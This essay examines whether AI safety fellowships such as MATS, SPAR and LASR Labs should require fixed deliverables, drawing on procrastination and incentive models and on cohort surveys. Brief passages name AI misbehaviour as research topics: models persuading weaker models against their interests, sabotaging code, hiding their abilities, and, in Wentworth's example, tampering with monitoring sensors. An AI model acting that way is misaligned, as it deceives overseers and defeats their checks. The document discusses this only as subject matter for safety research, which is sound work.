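SPAR holds its Demo Day in Gather Town, a virtual venue. SPAR (2025) announced more than 40 projects for the event on May 11, 2025, from a round with over 160 researchers. By December 13, SPAR had more than 90 projects to show and an hour and a half for the posters. A visitor who spent five minutes on each project could see 18, or fewer than one in five, so a mentee's title and opening sentence mattered a great deal.

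The hour of lightning talks ended at 11:30, when the career fair began, so a mentee could finish a talk and be speaking to a recruiter a few minutes later. The fair's first half hour was for SPAR participants only, and the next hour was open to the public. The employers included METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI.

The best posters and talks can also win prize money. SPAR says on its website for the spring 2026 round that it awarded $7,000 in total the previous year, and that posters and lightning talks would again be eligible. The chance of a job is probably a stronger incentive than a share of $7,000. But a recruiter can ask for the paper and interview the mentee before hiring, so a good poster should be less likely to make up for a weak project in hiring than in a contest decided the same day.

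A program can combine short talks with a closer look at the evidence. At BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, where the training organization shows the top projects from a short course, each presenter first speaks for two or three minutes. Visitors then choose a project and join a smaller group, where the presenter goes into more depth and takes questions. This format would be hard to use for 90 projects, because many groups would have only one or two visitors.

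### Blog posts, reports and papers

The format of a written output affects how carefully people check it. A fellow can publish a blog post as soon as it is ready, and readers may or may not criticize it in the comments. Blog posts suit partial results and failed experiments that other people should know about. A report usually goes to a particular reader, such as a mentor or a government office, who may care more about a clear recommendation than a new method.

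A team can release a preprint whenever it chooses. Conference workshops review papers before accepting them, but usually take shorter and less finished work than the main conference. Main conference reviewers expect a complete argument and are likely to object if a control or an obvious comparison is missing, so good evidence matters much more for a conference paper than for a closing talk.

Some projects do not fit into a paper. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) published a model for forecasting AI progress as a website, and two of the four authors were MATS fellows. Another fellow from summer 2025 presented Petri, a tool that lets researchers test a hypothesis about a model's behavior in 10 to 20 minutes instead of taking weeks to build their own test. For a tool like that, the number of users may be a better measure of success than the opinion of a few reviewers.

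Fellows nevertheless have strong reasons to want a paper. At the end of winter 2023–24, MATS fellows named their publication record more often than any other obstacle to a research career. But a team that submits a paper by the last day usually waits months for the reviewers' decision, and some papers never receive one. Of the 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042, or about 26%, and the organizers rejected another 779 without review for breaking rules on procedure or content.

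### When a conference sets the deadline

LASR Labs ran its summer 2026 program from July 20 to October 16. After a week of choosing projects, teams had 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. A preprint was enough, so a team could use all 12 weeks. But a team that wanted to submit to a conference with an earlier deadline would have to finish by then.

Missing a conference deadline can mean waiting months for another suitable one. A team cannot avoid this by submitting to several places at once, because ICLR does not accept papers under review at another conference or journal. Mentors who publish at these conferences know the dates and may plan the project around them from the start.

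The table works backward from two possible submission dates for a team in that program. The September 25 conference date and the intermediate steps are invented but reasonable for a team writing its first paper.

| Step | Submission on the program's last day | Submission to the earlier conference |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the paper | October 16 | September 25 |
| Finish checking numbers, references and code | October 14 | September 23 |
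| Settle the title, abstract and authors | October 9 | September 18 |
| Send a full draft to the supervisor and an outside reader | October 5 | September 14 |
| Stop new experiments | September 25 | September 4 |
| Have a first complete set of results | September 11 | August 21 |
| Start the project | July 27 | July 27 |

Both schedules allow three weeks between the last new experiment and submission. The team needs the first week to write the draft, the second to get comments and the third to correct mistakes. It can still repeat an experiment if a reader finds a problem, but it has to leave new questions for another paper.

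The conference date shortens the project by a quarter, from 12 weeks to nine, but it cuts the time for experiments by a third, from nine weeks to six, because the paper still takes three weeks to write. If the team spends its first two weeks getting code to work, it has four weeks left to run experiments. The team could write faster, but then the supervisor would probably have less time to find errors.

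A paper can also fail for administrative reasons. ICLR has a separate deadline for abstracts, after which it tells all authors to register as reviewers. If none of them does, ICLR can reject the paper without reading it. Teams without a qualified reviewer are exempt, but on a team of beginners the supervisor may be the only qualified author, and then has to remember to register.

A slower alternative is to submit to a journal such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts papers all year, so a team can submit when the work is ready. A fellow who takes this route can still present at a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS (2026) has included 88 papers from such journals in its program, 64 of them from *Transactions*. But without a deadline, a team that has dispersed after the program can easily put the paper off.

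### Work unfinished on the last day

Some posters from MATS's August 2025 symposium describe unfinished work. One fellow wrote that the paper would measure how AI models persuade weaker models to act against their own interests. Another, testing a method for isolating dangerous knowledge, had confined a model's knowledge of French to certain parts of the network and planned to try realistic cases next. The abstract for a third project, on whether an AI model sabotages code, contained two questions and no findings.

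For fellows with an extension, the symposium comes in the middle of the project. The extension usually starts about two weeks after the main program ends, and in 2024 MATS expected fellows to use it to turn their projects into publications. For the current cohort, MATS says fellows with Anthropic mentors often receive further funding and mentorship to finish their projects, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

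SPAR offers an optional continuation after its three-month program and says many mentors and mentees keep working together. At LASR Labs, teams must submit something by the last day, but reviewers may ask for more experiments after the stipend has ended and the team members have taken other jobs. One or two members may then have to run those experiments in their spare time, possibly without the program's computing resources.

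Fellows who neither continue nor submit a paper can still leave the code, the data and a short account of what they tried, including the runs that failed. Reading it could save another fellow several weeks. But documenting failed runs competes for time with preparing the talk or poster in the final week, and does little to impress an audience.

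## The case for fixed deliverables

Most fellows who don't document their failed runs intend to write them up later. Supporters of fixed deliverables doubt that many will, because by then the fellows will have forgotten many of the details or started new jobs.

### Why people put off writing up

Economists often explain procrastination by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe it with a simple formula, known as the beta-delta model:

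U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how pleasant or unpleasant the present week is, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same for later weeks. Delta (δ) is ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of each further week by the same proportion. Beta (β) is the bias toward the present. If beta is 1, there is no bias, and if it is 0.5, everything in the future counts half as much as it would without the bias.

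This makes people change their minds. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. With a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, the two options feel like 3.5 and 4 hours at that point. But on April 1 the seven hours are immediate and feel like seven, while the eight hours still feel like four, so the person waits.

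A hypothetical fellow in a ten-week program has the same beta and delta. Writing up the work would take 6 units of effort in week 1, and the effort would rise by 2 units each week after that, because there is more to describe and the fellow remembers less of it.

| Week | Cost of writing now | How next week's cost feels now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 |
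| 10 | 24 | No next week |

A fellow who compares only this week with next will keep putting off the writeup until week 10, when it takes 24 units of effort. If the program requires it by the end of week 4, the fellow still waits until the deadline, but the writeup takes only 12. The numbers are made up, and nobody can write a full report in week 1. But fellows can keep proper notes from the start, and many probably put that off in the same way.

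Even a mild bias can lead to a long delay. With a beta of 0.8, a fellow in week 1 does the writeup immediately, because it takes 6 units of effort now and next week's 8 feel like 6.4. But if the fellow is ill for the first two weeks, the writeup takes 10 units in week 3, while next week's 12 feel like 9.6, so the fellow puts it off every week until week 10. Each week of waiting adds 2 units, which is a smaller share of the total as the job grows and so discourages delay less.

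Much depends on whether people know this about themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they always expect to behave better next week, and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't. They imagine someone with a beta of 0.5 who must skip one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The naive person puts off the report until the last Saturday and misses the best film, while the sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday because they foresee that they would otherwise delay until the last.

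In the ten-week example, a sophisticated fellow would write in week 1, 3 or 4, depending on how they choose between options that feel equally bad, and the burden would be between 6 and 12. A deadline therefore helps naive fellows most. Newcomers who have never written a paper have little experience of how long they put off writing one, so they may well be more naive about this delay than their mentors are.

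Not all delay is procrastination, though, since a fellow whose code is broken may be right to fix it before writing anything. In *Incentives For Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) find that when a supervisor cannot tell how hard the task is for the worker at a given moment, the best workable incentives for procrastinators usually punish delay more heavily as time passes. A single final deadline is a crude version of this, with no penalty in week 9 and a severe one in week 10. MATS softens the deadline by accepting incomplete results at the symposium, so a fellow with broken code can still give a talk.

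### Why one deadline at the end may be too few

One argument for requiring milestones before the final paper comes from *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002), which considers a two-stage project that brings no benefit until both stages are complete. People are most likely to stall on the stage that takes more effort. If that is the second stage, a naive person may do the first and never finish, which is worse than not starting. People are least likely to delay when a given total effort is split equally between the stages.

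But people left to themselves tend to choose the uneven split. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a 12-hour job that takes two days, with at most eight hours of work on each. With a beta of 0.5, on the first morning, working six hours each day feels like nine hours in total (6 + 3), while working four and then eight feels like eight (4 + 4). So the person leaves the longer day for last and then has a stronger reason to put it off.

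Writing a research plan in week 5 gets some of the paper written early. The threat model and theory of change can become most of the introduction, and the planned experiments can become a draft of the methods. SPAR's midterm and final reports in 2025 divided the writing in a similar way. The 2002 model doesn't match a fellowship exactly, because the people in it have unlimited time, whereas a fellow's stipend and office end on a known date. Finding out how many fellows behave like the people in the model requires experiments with real deadlines.

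### Planning and presenting as skills

MATS gave three reasons for the research plan in summer 2023. It wanted the plan to teach fellows to contribute to a research strategy with a clear goal, give MATS something to evaluate for the extension, and make fellows' later grant proposals easier to write. MATS wanted the closing talk to give fellows practice in communication, make them pull together the whole summer's work, and provide its grant manager and the wider field with data on the projects.

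Some of these reasons are more about the program than the fellow, but MATS also put effort into the teaching. In winter 2023–24 it held weekly sessions of short, informal, low-stakes talks. In the week of the symposium it held "PowerPoint Karaoke", in which fellows presented someone else's slides. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund ran a workshop on how the fund makes decisions.

Only some of this fits into ten weeks. In 2024 a commenter suggested that fellows should gradually take over writing the weekly reports to their mentors, since keeping a supervisor informed is an important research skill. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill was important but was reluctant to spend much of the main program on it, because fellows were already very short of time. The same objection applies to plans and talks, so MATS seems to have judged that these are worth the time and that having fellows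 write the weekly reports mostly isn't.

Fellows' own ratings only modestly support the idea that the plan teaches planning. At the end of summer 2023, fellows rated their improvement on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages were 7.2 for technical skill, 6.9 for adjusting the direction of their research and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. In the winter, fellows rated their abilities at the start and at the end. Theory of change rose by 1.25 points, less than technical skill, knowledge of the field or research taste. By their own ratings, then, both cohorts improved least at the ability that the plan exercises most directly. That ability may be harder to learn, and it might have improved even less without the plan.

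Plan scores were at most weakly related to mentors' ratings of the same fellows in MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned and apparently machine-assisted analysis from May 2026 (SRP and FRP are two names for the plan). The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.23 for 72 fellows in winter 2024–25, 0.11 for 98 in summer 2025 and 0.06 for 86 in winter 2026. With groups this small, the last two are indistinguishable from zero. Plan scores predicted publications no better than they predicted mentors' ratings.

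Writing the plan may still have been useful despite these low correlations. Mentors may value good execution, while the graders looked for a good reason to do the project. The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows do the thinking, and relying on mentors to judge how well a fellow did. That is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but it makes it harder to justify using the grade to decide who gets an extension.

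### Did the new plan teach grant writing?

MATS reported that far fewer fellows saw grant writing as an obstacle to their careers by the end of its winter 2023–24 program, when it ranked as the least important obstacle on the list. It attributed the change to its updated research plan, which it had modeled on a Long-Term Future Fund application, and to workshops on grant applications and theories of change.

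MATS asked the cohorts before and after the change how confident they felt about submitting a grant proposal, and their answers allow a rough test.

| Cohort | Unconfident or very unconfident at the start | Confident or very confident at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, before the redesign | 70% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24, after the redesign | 69% | 82% |

At most 30% of the summer fellows could have been confident at the start, so the confident share rose by at least 50 percentage points. The same calculation for the winter gives a rise of at least 51 points. In cohorts of about 60 people, a difference of one or two points is about one fellow, so whatever raised confidence in the winter had worked nearly as well the summer before.

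The older plan may already have been enough to give fellows confidence. Many summer fellows reused parts of it in real grant applications, and they also had a workshop with a grantmaker. Or fellows may have gained confidence by writing the real application, which they would have done without any plan. To find out, MATS would have to compare fellows who wrote a plan with similar fellows who applied for grants without one.

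Confidence also doesn't guarantee ability. Most of the winter fellows who applied to the fund received money, but there is no comparable figure for the summer. Asking a grantmaker to compare pairs of proposals from the two cohorts, without knowing which was which, could have revealed more about the redesign than either survey.

### Finished work as evidence for employers and funders

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 program. Reviewers can't get to know that many applicants, so they have to rely on evidence they can check quickly. Employers with many applicants face much the same problem. A finished project is one of the few pieces of such evidence that show research ability directly.

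The alternatives don't look very good. MATS (2026), the overview of the same unsigned analysis, reports that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into the program but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because MATS mostly admitted people with good scores, which left little variation to compare. The overview recommends that reviewers keep looking at applicants' publication records, the most consistent signal it found across cohorts.

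Mentors also like to see applicants do research before choosing them. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, took 30 trainees before the winter 2023–24 program and kept ten, based mainly on a two-week research sprint. This takes a mentor much more time than reading a paper, and most employers could not do it for every applicant.

At the end of the summer 2023 MATS program, 75% of fellows named the lack of a publication record as an obstacle to their career, more than at the start. In the following cohort, the number fell during the program. MATS thought these fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, whereas some earlier fellows had repeatedly changed direction. Supporters of fixed deliverables see this as a success, although some of those changes of direction may have been good decisions.

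In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them replied. Since starting MATS, 68% had published safety research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. 38% said MATS had helped them get through hiring rounds by giving them legible career capital, meaning evidence of ability that a stranger can recognize. One respondent said that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS had "led directly" to a job.

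The survey's most favorable figure for the program is that 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. But that includes people who only said "possibly", and only 46% of alumni responded, perhaps the more successful ones. More importantly, MATS required a plan and a talk but no paper. These alumni had a mentor, a stipend and two or three months with little else to do, any of which could explain a publication. The survey is good evidence that finished work is useful to have, but much weaker evidence that fellows need a compulsory deadline to produce it.

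### What writing shows the writer

Writing can also improve a project before anyone else reads it, because it is harder to leave a claim vague on paper than in conversation. A fellow can tell a friendly listener that a detector works without being asked what that means.

Suppose the fellow who studies hidden chemistry knowledge drafts an abstract in week 8 that says the method detects hidden abilities in language models. But the experiments covered three small models and one subject, and the fellow had hidden the knowledge behind a password. An accurate version would say that fine-tuning recovered password-protected chemistry knowledge in two of three small models. Comparing the two claims shows roughly which experiments are missing. By week 10 the fellow would only have time to correct the abstract, but in week 8 there might still be time to run one of those experiments, such as testing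 a second subject.

If this is the main benefit, programs should care less about the final paper than about an early draft that somebody criticizes, because a fellow working alone can always keep a vague sentence that sounds better and takes less work. The evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. One fellow from summer 2023 reported becoming more critical about whether the work fixed anything, but the comment was about the whole program, and conversations with mentors and peers could have had the same effect.

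### Would good fellows finish anyway?

The publication figures suggest that many would. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, from the same unsigned analysis, counts publications by cohort. Of the 73 fellows whose last cohort was the seventh, which began in winter 2024–25, 56 (77%) had published at least once by about May 2026, though the program did not require a paper. Mentors in winter 2023–24 similarly thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year if they wanted to.

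A supporter can answer that a program doesn't know in advance which fellows will finish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the analysis's predictions from application data ranked the one who published higher about three times in four. Even this is probably optimistic, according to the analysis, because the predictions were tested on the same fellows used to make them. In the two most recent cohorts, an applicant's earlier publication record was the best predictor. Fixed deliverables are therefore likely to matter most for people who have not finished a research project before, the people a training program most needs to help.

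A deadline also does little harm to fellows who don't need it, if the work is small. MATS estimates that the plan and the talk together take 8 to 12 hours, or 2–3% of ten 40-hour weeks. One alumnus still complained that the two had taken quite a bit of time away from research, so the estimates may be low for some people.

This defense is weaker for a compulsory paper. In the LASR Labs schedule worked out earlier, writing and checking took three of the 12 weeks. A fellow who would have published anyway loses little, but one whose project has failed or needs another two months may have to spend those three weeks on a paper that hardly anyone will use.

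### When an AI system can write the draft

Finished work is good evidence of skill only if a weaker researcher would have had trouble producing it. AI systems can now draft text and code quickly, so a polished report is less evidence of skill than it was a few years ago.

Programs already face this problem in admissions. For summer 2026, MATS did not allow applicants to use language models in any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly permitted it. MATS monitors for this and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. According to the overview from May 2026, applications in which a detection tool found more AI-written text were already doing worse in selection. The overview recommends a more explicit policy, partly for fairness. In the same round, MATS used a language model to screen applicants and score their materials.

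A ban on AI use is harder to apply to a fellow's research, where using AI to write code is often sensible. But a fellow still has to understand the project well enough to defend it, and an AI system cannot easily supply that understanding. Questions at a poster session can test it, and a mentor who has followed the work since week 1 knows which ideas came from the fellow. This makes the talk and the poster more valuable relative to the written report, as long as somebody asks difficult questions.

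The argument from procrastination also holds when AI makes writing easier. If an AI system halves the effort in every week of the ten-week example, the fellow in week 1 compares 3 now with what feels like 2 next week, and still waits. By week 10, the delay means an effort of 12 instead of 24, but it lasts just as long. A fellow who lets the AI system write the abstract may also never notice the gap between its claims and what the experiments covered.

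## The case that they favor quick, presentable results

A deadline can help a fellow finish but also push them toward the wrong project. Suppose the fellow who studies hidden abilities has two ideas at the start of a 12-week program. The safer idea is to repeat an existing experiment on newer models. The other is to look for a sign of hidden ability that works even when a model has learned on its own to hide what it can do, though nobody knows whether such a sign exists.

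| | Safe project | Open project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a result | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of a result in time | 90% | 15% |
| Expected value | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nothing to show | 10% | 85% |

The numbers are invented, and a project with no result by the deadline counts as worth nothing. On average, the open project does more for safety. But a fellow who chooses it will probably have no findings to put on a poster and lose recruiters' attention to other fellows.

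If the fellow also gets a personal benefit, s, from having any result to show, the safe project is worth 1.8 + 0.9s to them and the open one 3.0 + 0.15s. The two are equal when s is 1.6, which is less than the value of the safe result itself. If s is any higher, even a fellow who cares a lot about AI safety will pick the safe project.

A program's organizers can take more risk than any one fellow because they have many projects. If 80 fellows all chose safe projects, about 72 would get results, worth 144 in total. If all 80 chose open projects, only about 12 would get results, but their results would be worth 240. The other 68 would have nothing to show, which is hard to explain to a funder.

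This comparison depends on the fellow having a 15% chance of success with the open project. If the chance is below 9%, the safe project also has the higher expected value. Much of the disagreement about fixed deliverables is about how likely beginners are to succeed at open projects.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied how rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

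In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides their attention between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. The worker enjoys the job up to a point, so they do some work without a bonus, and they don't care how they divide it between tasks. But once there is a bonus, an hour on the measured task pays better than an hour on anything else, so the worker spends every hour on it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage.

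For example, a fellow might be happy to work 40 hours a week, and the value of the week might be the hours spent on presentable experiments multiplied by the hours spent checking whether the results mean anything. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for presentable results might get the fellow to work 45 hours but spend them all on experiments, which gives 45 × 0 = 0.

This is an extreme case, because an hour spent on one task makes the other exactly as much harder as an hour of that other task would. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best bonus. If the employer can measure the first task without error and the second not at all, it reduces to:

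bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of the measured task. C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the unmeasured task.

Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If preparing results takes energy the fellow needs to check them, the ratio might be 0.5, and the best bonus is zero. If writing up the results makes mistakes easier to find, the ratio might be −0.5, and the best bonus is 2, twice the direct value of the presentable work. The model therefore supports fixed deliverables if writing helps fellows think, and counts against them if it mostly takes time from thinking. Both can happen in the same project. Drafting an abstract in week 8 may expose a gap in the argument, but rearranging a poster in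 week 10 probably won't.

Most fellows work hard without a bonus, as the model assumes, and their stipend is already a fixed wage. But a mentor who talks to a fellow every week can judge some of the work that the model treats as unmeasurable. Much of the reward for presentable results also comes from employers and funders, who would still want to see papers if a program no longer required them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and rewarding mainly the first worker for results. A program could similarly require papers for experimental projects but not for exploratory ones. This wouldn't help within a single project, because the same person usually has to run the experiment and question its results.

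### Why exploration needs room for early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, adds that workers often can't know whether a new method works well until they try it. In each of his model's two periods, the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method.

Suppose the conventional method works 60% of the time and the new one has a 50% chance of working at first. If the new method succeeds, its chance rises to 90% in the next period. If it fails, its chance falls to 10% and the worker goes back to the conventional method. Trying the new method first gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.25 successes on average, compared with 1.2 for using the conventional method twice. The worker is more likely to fail in the first period but learns which method to use in the second.

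In a fellowship, the first period could be the main program and the second could be the extension. The fellow's preferred method then depends on what earns a reward. The table shows the average number of rewarded successes.

| What earns a reward | Conventional method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in either period | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Success in either period, but an early failure ends the project | 0.96 | 0.95 |
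| Success in the first period only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Success in the second period only | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Ending the project after an early failure is enough to make the conventional method slightly better for the fellow. Ignoring the first period triples the advantage of exploring, from 0.05 to 0.15.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success that doesn't last. It pays for success in the second period, and sometimes for an early failure, because a failure can be good evidence that the worker tried something new. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

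The employer also has to commit to this contract in advance. Manso shows that a series of short contracts sometimes cannot get people to explore, because rewarding early success leads workers to use the conventional method and rewarding early failure leads them to do nothing. A 12-week program followed by a competitive extension looks a lot like two short contracts.

However, the threat of ending a project also stops people from shirking, so it does more harm than good only if caution is a bigger problem for the employer than laziness. Fellows have usually beaten many other applicants for their places, so caution is probably the bigger problem.

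The threat is also fairly weak at MATS, which accepts about 80% of those who apply for an extension. In the example, exploring is still the better choice if more than one in six fellows can continue after an early failure. But the 80% covers all applicants, and the rate after a failed project may be much lower.

Manso assumes that the employer sees only results, whereas a mentor also sees what the fellow tried. He notes that the better an employer can observe the work, the more the reward can depend on the work itself, though results stop mattering only if the employer observes it perfectly. His argument therefore applies less strongly to a mentor's endorsement than to the opinion of a recruiter who spends five minutes at a poster. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) provides some experimental support for the basic idea. It found that laboratory subjects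 explored more when their pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

Telling people that they are allowed to fail is not always enough to make them take risks. Manso reports that Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader said the team was trying to sell itself to the bank and would not be accepted if it failed too often. Fellows may feel the same about a symposium that officially welcomes incomplete results.

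### Wentworth's streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) makes a related argument about AI safety as a whole. He compares most researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks the field rewards people for working on easy problems, whether or not humanity has to solve them to survive.

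Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two recent graduates, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or AI Safety Camp or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when humans can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He has some small but tangible outputs, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that is likely to matter, but seeing that Bob has produced something is much easier than judging what it is worth.

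Safe projects can come to dominate a field even if everyone starts with the question they think most important. Suppose 100 newcomers start on safe projects and 100 on open ones, with the same chances of getting a result as in the first example (90% and 15%), and only those who get a result stay in the field. After one round, 90 people are left on safe projects and 15 on open ones. After two rounds, 81 and about two are left.

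Wentworth admits that selection would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob can explain why a field drifts toward easy problems, but it doesn't show whether the drift is bad. To support the claim that it is, he relies on earlier writing by himself and others, and he says he did not write the essay to convince people who disagree.

Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to monitor it, which would make some failures undetectable. She wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, for example by arguing that a simplified version of the problem is still useful or that future AI systems will solve the rest. A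 research plan due in five weeks would also give Carol a respectable reason to choose the easier problem.

But Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. He thinks university clubs in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, mostly bring in fairly typical science and engineering students. In his view, progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and no short training program can replace years of technical study.

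If Wentworth is right, dropping the closing talk would give Alice more time, but she would still be stuck. In terms of the first example, he thinks a typical recruit's chance of success with an open project is close to zero, and that the safe project is worth much less than 2. This supports recruiting different people more than it supports changing the current fellows' deadlines.

LessWrong readers disagreed about the essay when they reviewed posts from 2024 about a year later. One reviewer thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another found his account of flinching and recruitment insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem. The second reviewer's point may be a better argument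 against fixed deliverables than Wentworth's, because a fellow who follows their curiosity often can't say in week 5 what they will have produced by week 12.

Wentworth cites ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example of people making progress on the core problems. One of its organizers shared some of his concerns but thought it silly to dismiss all mainstream research, and called work on debate vitally important. So even people who want more theory disagree about whether Bob is wasting his time.

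### What other critics blame

One MATS mentor has described a three-month internship in 2017 that consisted mostly of sitting around and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts but nothing that a stranger could easily judge. The mentor believes it led to deeper thinking later, though it is hard to know how much the internship contributed.

The same mentor says that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily judge. For a recent cohort, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce anything. On this account, the pressure comes more from fellows' careers than from the program's own requirements, and mentors can address it through whom they select. Selecting this way may favor people who can afford to wait for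 a job.

Another critic blamed the training and, before the summer 2023 program, wrote an open letter asking the organizers of MATS, then called SERI MATS, for many more seminars on the philosophy and methods of science. The critic argued that independent researchers in such a young field have to be unusually good at judging what an experiment can show. University students learn this from their advisers over several years, which fellows cannot do in a few months. The critic wanted fellows who study the inner workings of AI models to choose experiments that test a particular scientific theory, instead of working through whatever problems were available.

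MATS replied that it had already run several workshops on research strategy and employed staff to help fellows with it. It also gives mentors the final say on which projects they offer. If a mentor offers only small, well-defined projects, a fellow's choice is limited before the program sets any deadlines.

Other criticism has focused on the mentors. One commenter suspected that mentors' ratings of MATS fellows had risen because more mentors wanted people with machine learning skills, and the program had become good at finding them. Another estimated that between a third and a half of the projects in the winter 2023–24 cohort were on the inner workings of AI models, and worried about sending strong engineers into one area on the advice of a few senior researchers when the engineers couldn't judge how useful the work was. MATS later moved away from that concentration, which raised the commenter's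 opinion of the program.

These shifts could happen under any system of deliverables. A MATS cohort with different mentors would study different things even if the required plan, talk and poster stayed the same. To blame the deliverables, a critic would have to show that fellows with the same mentor choose less risky research questions when they have to present by a fixed date.

Projects can also drift away from safety altogether. One reader warned applicants to a fellowship that two papers from its previous round were not primarily about AI safety, but acknowledged that this judgment might be controversial. One of the papers found that reasoning models sometimes get worse at a problem when they reason for longer, and it had a section on what this meant for alignment. A machine learning conference would have no reason to object to a paper that isn't primarily about safety, so a team that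 needs a publication has less reason to worry about this drift than a team that has to defend its theory of change.

Fellows may also avoid theory for a historical reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered mathematical work on what it means for a system to be an agent, later became extremely pessimistic about solving alignment in time. One theorist thinks this convinced many people that the approach was doomed. Fellows who believe that would avoid such work even if they had unlimited time.

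### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that the main program is only meant to be a start. MATS found that almost all fellows who joined the spring 2024 extension did so because they were excited to continue their research. They generally felt they had just begun to build momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could easily judge.

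Most of these fellows had not finished, which weakens the argument that the closing talk forces fellows to finish something small. But one of them valued the extension because it was less structured and left more time to explore independently. If fellows explore mainly after the deadlines, critics can reasonably ask why fellows should have to wait that long, and what happens to those who don't get an extension.

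MATS has also defended its overall approach in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, where it says that its curriculum works on breadth, depth and epistemology (how researchers know what they claim to know), so fellows are supposed to learn more than how to finish a project. In its reply to the open letter, it described the research agendas it supports as a diverse portfolio that might be useful in different worlds. This is a reason to support many kinds of research, but not obviously a reason to give each project a short deadline, and if anything, a program with many projects can let some of them fail.

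The defenders' best argument is probably that most beginners are not yet ready for open questions. In a discussion of the open letter, one reply pointed out that students in established sciences often learn by spending years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. Many fellows had similarly taken their projects from a published list of problems to build skills. Somebody who has never found a bug in their own experiment will learn more from a project that works by week 6 than from being stuck for 12 weeks, and will be better prepared for a harder question later.

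A similar defense applies to shorter and cheaper programs. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought the camp's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS, but valued the camp as early education for people testing whether the work suits them. Finishing a small project lets them find out quickly, though they could reach the wrong conclusion, because someone who enjoys 12 weeks of well-defined experiments may not enjoy years of unclear ones.

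This reply works only if fellows do move on to harder questions. In Wentworth's story, Bob never does, because of his first small success. Neither side has followed fellows long enough to settle this. Doing so would require recording how ambitious their questions were during the program and again two or three years later.

At least some people can do open-ended work under fixed deadlines. In 2023, PIBBSS took 18 fellows and introduced a closing symposium and three project reports, due at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) credits the reports with increasing the amount and quality of work that others could judge.

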